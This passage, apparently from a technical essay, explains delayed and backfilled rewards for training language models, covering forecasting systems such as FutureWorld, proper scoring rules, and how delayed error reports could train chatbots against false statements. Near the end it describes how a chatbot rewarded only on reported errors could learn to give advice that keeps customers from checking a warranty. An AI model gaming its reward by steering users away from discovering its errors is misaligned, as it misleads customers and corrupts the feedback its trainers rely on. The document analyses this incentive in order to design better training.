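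Norm-ITPO can pick out the turn that made a conversation succeed, but not the turn, such as a false claim, that made it fail completely. It multiplies every turn's share by the final result, so if the result is 0, every turn gets 0. In the medical task, a wrong diagnosis scores 0, so the turn that led to it gets the same reward as the sensible questions around it. The plain version of ITPO can give a turn a negative reward, as RUDDER can.

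### Accuracy and truthfulness

The medical task comes closest to measuring truthfulness. A language model judge gives 0 points for a wrong diagnosis, 1 to 3 for a correct diagnosis with a poor or made-up recommendation, and 8 to 10 for an accurate result, so making up a treatment lowers the score sharply. But the reported average combines wrong diagnoses, poor advice and invented advice, so we can't tell from the rise from 65.1 to 69.2 whether the model made things up less often. False statements that the model makes before reaching a correct diagnosis also don't affect the score.

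TRACE and Self-Credit measure whether the final answer is correct, which is related to truthfulness but not the same. Both give a wrong answer a final reward no lower than "I don't know", so an agent that has found nothing loses no reward by making up an answer. Better credit assignment can teach the agent to find the evidence more often, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Tao and colleagues also limit their claims to short answers that a program can check. They doubt that the probability of one correct text would measure progress well when many answers are acceptable.

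None of these experiments counts false statements turn by turn and tests whether the method assigns the penalty to them. A test modeled on the invented warranty conversation could plant false claims at known turns, let simulated users discover them after different delays, and measure how much of the lost rating each method assigns to the false claim. It could cover only discoveries made before the conversation ends.

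## FutureWorld: rewards that wait for the facts

RUDDER can only move a reward that arrives before the episode ends, but many errors are discovered days or months later. A training system can still account for them if it keeps a record of each answer and computes the reward once the facts that settle the answer are known. This reward is called a delayed verification reward, and attaching it to the record is called backfilling. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this daily with language models that predict real events.

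### One day's predictions

At 20:00, the system gives a model questions about events that should be settled by the next evening, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. The model makes four separate attempts at each question and must search the web at least once before giving a probability. The system stores the searches, the results and the final probability. At 20:30 the next day, it looks up what happened, adds a reward to every stored attempt, and updates the model with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task.

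Programs turn events listed on 72 websites into yes-or-no questions, and a language model removes those that are trivial, harmful or impossible to verify. About 2,050 questions a day remain, and the system picks 500 spread across different subjects.

If p is the stated probability and z is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, the reward is

r = −(p − z)².

Suppose one model states a probability of 0.95 for the Dallas temperature and another states 0.6:

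| Stated probability | Reward if the event happens | Reward if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.0025 | −0.9025 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

If the temperature falls outside the range, both forecasts are wrong, but the confident one loses 2.5 times as much. The confident forecast scores about 0.16 higher than the cautious one when the temperature falls within the range and about 0.54 lower when it doesn't, so its average reward is higher only if the temperature is more than 77.5% likely to fall within the range.

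If an event has a true probability of q, a model that states p earns an average reward of −q(1 − q) − (p − q)². The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is zero only when p = q, so the model does best by stating the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one isn't a proper scoring rule. If a model assigns an event a 60% probability, its expected reward for answering "yes" is 0.6 by that estimate, however confident the answer sounds. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained this way will become overconfident.

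FutureWorld gives a model a reward of −1 if it outputs no valid probability, the same as for complete certainty in the wrong outcome. Refusing to answer therefore never earns more than answering, and a model that has no information about the outcome can output 0.5 and lose only 0.25.

### A wait without a discount

FutureWorld is a contextual bandit, like standard RLHF, so the discount factor from one question to the next is effectively 0. The outcome still counts in full because the system attaches it directly to the prediction. There are no training steps between the two to discount over, so the reward would be the same even if the outcome took a year to arrive.

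The same approach would work for the refused phone repair. When each day was a step and γ was 0.9, a refusal after 21 days had a weight of 0.11. If the shop had stored the chatbot's answer and backfilled the refusal as the reward for that answer, the refusal would have a weight of 1 at any discount factor.

Delay still does harm, because the model keeps making the same mistakes until the feedback arrives. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, calculated limits on this harm for simpler learners. In their setting, late feedback carries a time stamp that identifies the decision it belongs to. They measure a learner by its regret, which here means the total reward it loses compared with the best fixed strategy.

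Delay adds to the regret when outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and multiplies it when outcomes can follow any pattern. With a fixed distribution, the amount added depends on the largest number of outcomes outstanding at any one time. For example, suppose a learner without delay has a regret of √n after n decisions, and 99 outcomes are outstanding. Ignoring constants, the upper limits on regret after a million decisions are 1,000 without delay, about 1,100 with delay and a fixed distribution, and 10,000 in the worst case.

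A chatbot's users and their questions change over time, so its situation probably falls between these two. In the stable case, delay does little harm in the long run, but only if the feedback eventually arrives.

### Eight days of training

Han and colleagues trained three small models, with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for eight consecutive days. They then tested the original models and all the daily versions on the same 500 questions on the same day, so differences in scores can't be due to easier questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day. The Brier score (the average squared error of the stated probabilities) and the calibration error (the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen) both fell, which also indicates better forecasts.

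FutureWorld also tried other formats, such as predicting a price or choosing among up to 26 options. Over five days, all three trained models scored higher than their untrained versions, and some beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

The models could also visit prediction markets, whose prices reflect the bettors' combined estimate. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to look up other people's estimates, a possibility that Han and colleagues leave to future work. Looking them up is sensible for a forecaster, but it's a different skill from weighing evidence.

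### Replaying events that have already happened

A model can also learn from events that are already over, as long as the outcomes are hidden from it. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions about events after the model's original training data ended. For each question, the model received only news published before the date of the prediction. A second model, with access to later news, determined what had happened. It wasn't given the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise to the rewards but can't favor forecasts that sound convincing.

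The results on 293 questions that people wrote for the forecasting site Metaculus were:

| | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, one forecast | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, a model seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |

The original model did hardly better than always answering 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. After training, its stated probabilities were off by about 10 percentage points on average, down from 22.

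All four researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells this kind of training data, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have released the model and data, which lets others check the result.

Turtel and colleagues rewarded the model with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, which is harsher than FutureWorld's reward. When an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.6 gets a reward of −0.9, 0.95 gets −3.0, and 0.999, the highest probability they allowed, gets −6.9. The choice between such rules may not matter much. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five of them on 965 new questions, and all five led to better Brier scores and calibration than the untrained model had.

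### Several forecasts of the same event

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have their agent forecast each event on several dates before it is settled, so that one outcome provides a reward for every forecast about it. The agent works in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment that replays past news, and on each date it can search only articles published by then. The training data had 1,028 events and 3,965 event-date pairs.

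Training lowered the Brier score of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores add up the errors over all possible outcomes of a question, on a scale from 0 to 2, so they aren't comparable with those above. Training on the same events with only one date each lowered the score only to 0.668. The extra dates helped most when the wait was longest, with an advantage of 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and 0.017 for those made within three days of the outcome.

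To find out what the model had learned, the researchers gave the articles it found to other models, and gave it the articles found by the untrained version. Better articles improved the score by 0.011 to 0.016. With the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one, so most of the improvement came from stating better probabilities.

A version in which the agent also kept a notebook from one date to the next did slightly worse. A likely reason is that each forecast gets only its own reward, so the agent gets no reward for writing a note that helps a later forecast. Backfilling attaches a late outcome to the right answer, but working out how one answer affects the next requires credit assignment, as in RUDDER.

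Ye and colleagues also show that standard GRPO can undo the effect of a proper scoring rule because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of attempts. Suppose an event is 90% likely and two attempts state 0.85 and 0.95. If the event happens, the higher forecast gets 0.02 more reward than the lower one, and if it doesn't, it gets 0.18 less. Since 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.1 × 0.18, the two effects cancel out and the average forecast stays at the correct 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps the same size. The higher forecast then gains as much when the event happens as it loses when it doesn't, and the event happens nine times out of ten, so training makes the model overconfident.

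In their experiments, this division made the probabilities worse and left accuracy about the same. Turtel and colleagues also leave it out. This division would be a poor choice for false answers in general, because it shrinks a rare, serious and delayed harm to the size of an everyday difference in approval.

### How much one outcome teaches

A single outcome can mislead even when it is known for certain. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, uses a die as an example. The right forecast for rolling a six is 1/6. When a six comes up, this forecast scores −0.69 under the squared-error rule, while a foolish forecast of 1 scores 0. Over many rolls, the right forecast averages −0.14 and the foolish one −0.83, but training needs many examples before the difference shows reliably. Until then, training also reinforces the reasoning behind lucky guesses. *LLM-based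 Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding single outcomes can teach models to rationalise them.

Levy avoided the wait and much of the noise by using the current price on a prediction market as the correct answer. After training on 512 questions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched the market's prices better than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. But this reward is again based on other people's opinions, although these people have money at stake. If traders believe something false, the model is trained to reproduce their error, and a test of agreement with the market won't reveal it.

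### Outcomes that miss the deadline

Over five days, FutureWorld found no answer to 35.65% of its questions at the scheduled time. Some websites were late to publish, and some events had been postponed or cancelled. The system discards these questions, so the slowest outcomes never affect the model.

This can bias training if questions that resolve slowly differ from those that resolve quickly. Suppose half of all elections are close, the favourite wins 60% of the close ones and 95% of the others, and close counts are never finished by the deadline. The favourite wins 77.5% of all elections but 95% of those in the training data. A model that can't distinguish close elections from the others in advance would learn to give the favourite a 95% chance in all of them.

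Han and colleagues acknowledge that discarding questions after one failed attempt wastes feedback. Trying again on later days would recover some of it. For this reason, their benchmark already waits two days instead of one.

A deadline limits how late a consequence can arrive and still affect training, much as a discount factor does. In the earlier calculation, honesty earned more reward when γᵈ, the weight left on the penalty, was above 0.16. With backfilling, it earns more when over 16% of discoveries come before the deadline. Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of a discovery is the same each day. If the average wait is 60 days, the system has to keep its records open for at least 10.5 days. If the average is 600 days, it needs 105. Keeping records open for longer doesn't cause the convergence problems of a γ close to 1, because the learner never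 has to estimate the value of later steps.

### Why silence doesn't mean that an answer was true

It is clear which FutureWorld questions are unanswered. But for ordinary chatbot answers, the feedback would often be an error report, and most answers would never get one. Counting every unreported answer as true would hide the errors that nobody has found yet, while discarding them all would leave data consisting almost entirely of errors.

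Online advertising has the same problem. Companies want to predict which clicks will lead to a purchase, but Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, reports that customers may buy up to a month after clicking. The paper adds a second model that predicts the delay. If the customer hasn't bought anything by the end of the predicted delay, the click counts as having led to no purchase. Before then, it is too early to tell.

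The same idea can be applied to error reports. Suppose that of 100 answers, 80 are true, 10 are false and will eventually be reported, and 10 are false but nobody will ever report them. If the reports come after 60 days on average, with exponential waiting times, the chance that an answer is false after t days of silence is

(0.1 + 0.1·e^(−t/60)) / (0.9 + 0.1·e^(−t/60)).

| Days without a report | Chance that a report is still to come | Chance that the answer is false |
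|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| 60 | 3.9% | 14.6% |
| 180 | 0.6% | 11.6% |
| No report ever | 0% | 11.1% |

Ten days without an error report is hardly any evidence that an answer is true. After 180 days, a report is very unlikely, but about one in nine of the unreported answers is still false. The comparison with advertising fails here because an unreported error is still an error, whereas a customer who never buys has made no purchase. No model of waiting times can show how many errors are never reported, so the company has to check some of the unreported answers itself.

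The waiting times also need a realistic model. *Display advertising* (2017) reports delays between a click and a purchase of anywhere from a few milliseconds to months. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues at Google, 2021) found that some delays are very long, and that delays differ between advertisers and change over time. The time before someone notices an error in a chatbot's answer probably varies at least as much. A wrong cooking time spoils dinner the same evening, while a wrong statement about a warranty may go unnoticed for a year. A model with a single average delay would classify the warranty answer as safe far too early.

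Another method works without predicting the delay. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) describes systems that label every case negative at first and add a positive example whenever the event occurs, however late. Applied to error reports, every answer would start as "no error". If 20 of 100 answers later turn out to be false, the data contain 100 "no error" examples and 20 "error" examples, so the error rate appears to be 20/120, or 16.7%. Dividing the 20 errors by the 100 original answers gives the correct 20%. Errors can be added at any time, but recent answers look better than they are because some of their errors haven't been reported yet.

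### Rewards for an older model's answers

The model may have changed by the time a reward arrives, and this happens even in FutureWorld. The model makes its new predictions at 20:00 and is updated on the previous day's outcomes half an hour later. From the second update on, each update therefore uses predictions from a version one update older than the one being trained.

Reinforcement learning methods such as PPO and GRPO can correct for this by weighting each answer by the current model's probability of giving it, divided by the old model's. If the probability has fallen from 20% to 2%, the answer counts a tenth as much. But the probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% more likely, the whole answer is about 145 times more likely. Weights this large make training unstable, so these methods limit them, which makes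 the correction inexact. A delay of one day is probably harmless. After six months, the company may have replaced the model entirely, and the reward would concern an answer that the new model would never give.

In that case, it's often better to keep the question and the facts and discard the old answer. The current model answers the question again, without access to anything published after it was first asked, and gets a reward for its new answer. *Future-as-Label* effectively does this. It works if the outcome doesn't depend on the answer, as with the weather in Dallas or the terms of a warranty, but not if the question is whether a customer was happy with a recommendation, because the customer only experienced the consequences of the old recommendation.

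### User corrections

The experiments with FutureWorld, *Future-as-Label* and *AlphaBet* measured forecasts, so they don't show whether the trained models make fewer false statements in ordinary conversation. Nobody seems to have published a system that backfills verified rewards for a chatbot's everyday factual answers, but researchers have studied some of the parts it would need.

One possible source of late rewards is users who point out a mistake. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much information such corrections contain. They inserted errors into good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect, and asked a model to improve the answers with or without feedback from a simulated user. They also used 1,000 examples of real feedback from recorded conversations. These are the shares of answers in which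 the model fixed the problem:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The results for real conversations are weaker evidence. A language model judged whether the new answer did what the user had asked. This criterion favours the version that was given the request, and the model's judgments agreed only weakly with a human's.

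Another model compared the two versions without seeing the feedback. In real conversations where only the version with feedback had fixed the problem, this judge preferred that version just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. This matters for training because a reward model could also give a low score to a genuine correction. A late reward should come from the correction itself rather than from a judge that sees only the answers.

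A filtering model classified only 47.9% of the real feedback as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. Much of the rest was about personal preferences rather than facts, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. The feedback also came from the same conversation as the answer, so it doesn't include errors that users discovered after the conversation ended.

Corrections can take effect without training. In *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study the correction lag, the time between a correction and the first answers that reflect it. Their system stores each correction and shows it to the model when a similar question comes up, so the lag is short. On three sets of factual questions, expert corrections raised its average score from 52.6 to 62.3. A system that retrained on the corrections improved from 52.5 to 57.3 and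 took longer.

Faulty corrections can do harm, though. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the score was 44.8 before the experts' corrections and 52.5 with correct answers and automatically retrieved evidence. The score was 32.5 when three quarters of the corrections contained a wrong answer, so a company that uses corrections from the public would need to check them first. Storing a correction also fixes only the answers to similar questions. It doesn't make a model less likely to make things up, which is the purpose of a late penalty in training.

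### Later behaviour and later checks

Advertising systems already train on what users do later, and a shop could similarly train its chatbot on returns and refused repairs. It would have to save the chatbot's answer with the customer's order number, so that repair staff could link a refusal to the conversation that caused it. The shop could then penalize that conversation in training months later. The link would need privacy safeguards, since it connects what customers write to what they buy.

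But such a reward depends on what the customer does, which the chatbot can influence. If only reported errors count, advice that keeps customers from checking the warranty raises the reward, as the remark about the manual did earlier. FutureWorld largely avoids this problem, because a forecast has practically no effect on the temperature in Dallas.

Fact-checks after the conversation also avoid it, if the checker picks answers at random instead of waiting for complaints. For a chatbot that gives a million answers a day, checking one in a thousand could mean 1,000 checks a day, twice the number of questions in FutureWorld's daily batch. For most factual questions, the delay is only the time the check takes, because the facts, such as the terms of a warranty, already exist when the customer asks. The checks would find errors that no customer notices, but only where the checker has a reliable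 source.
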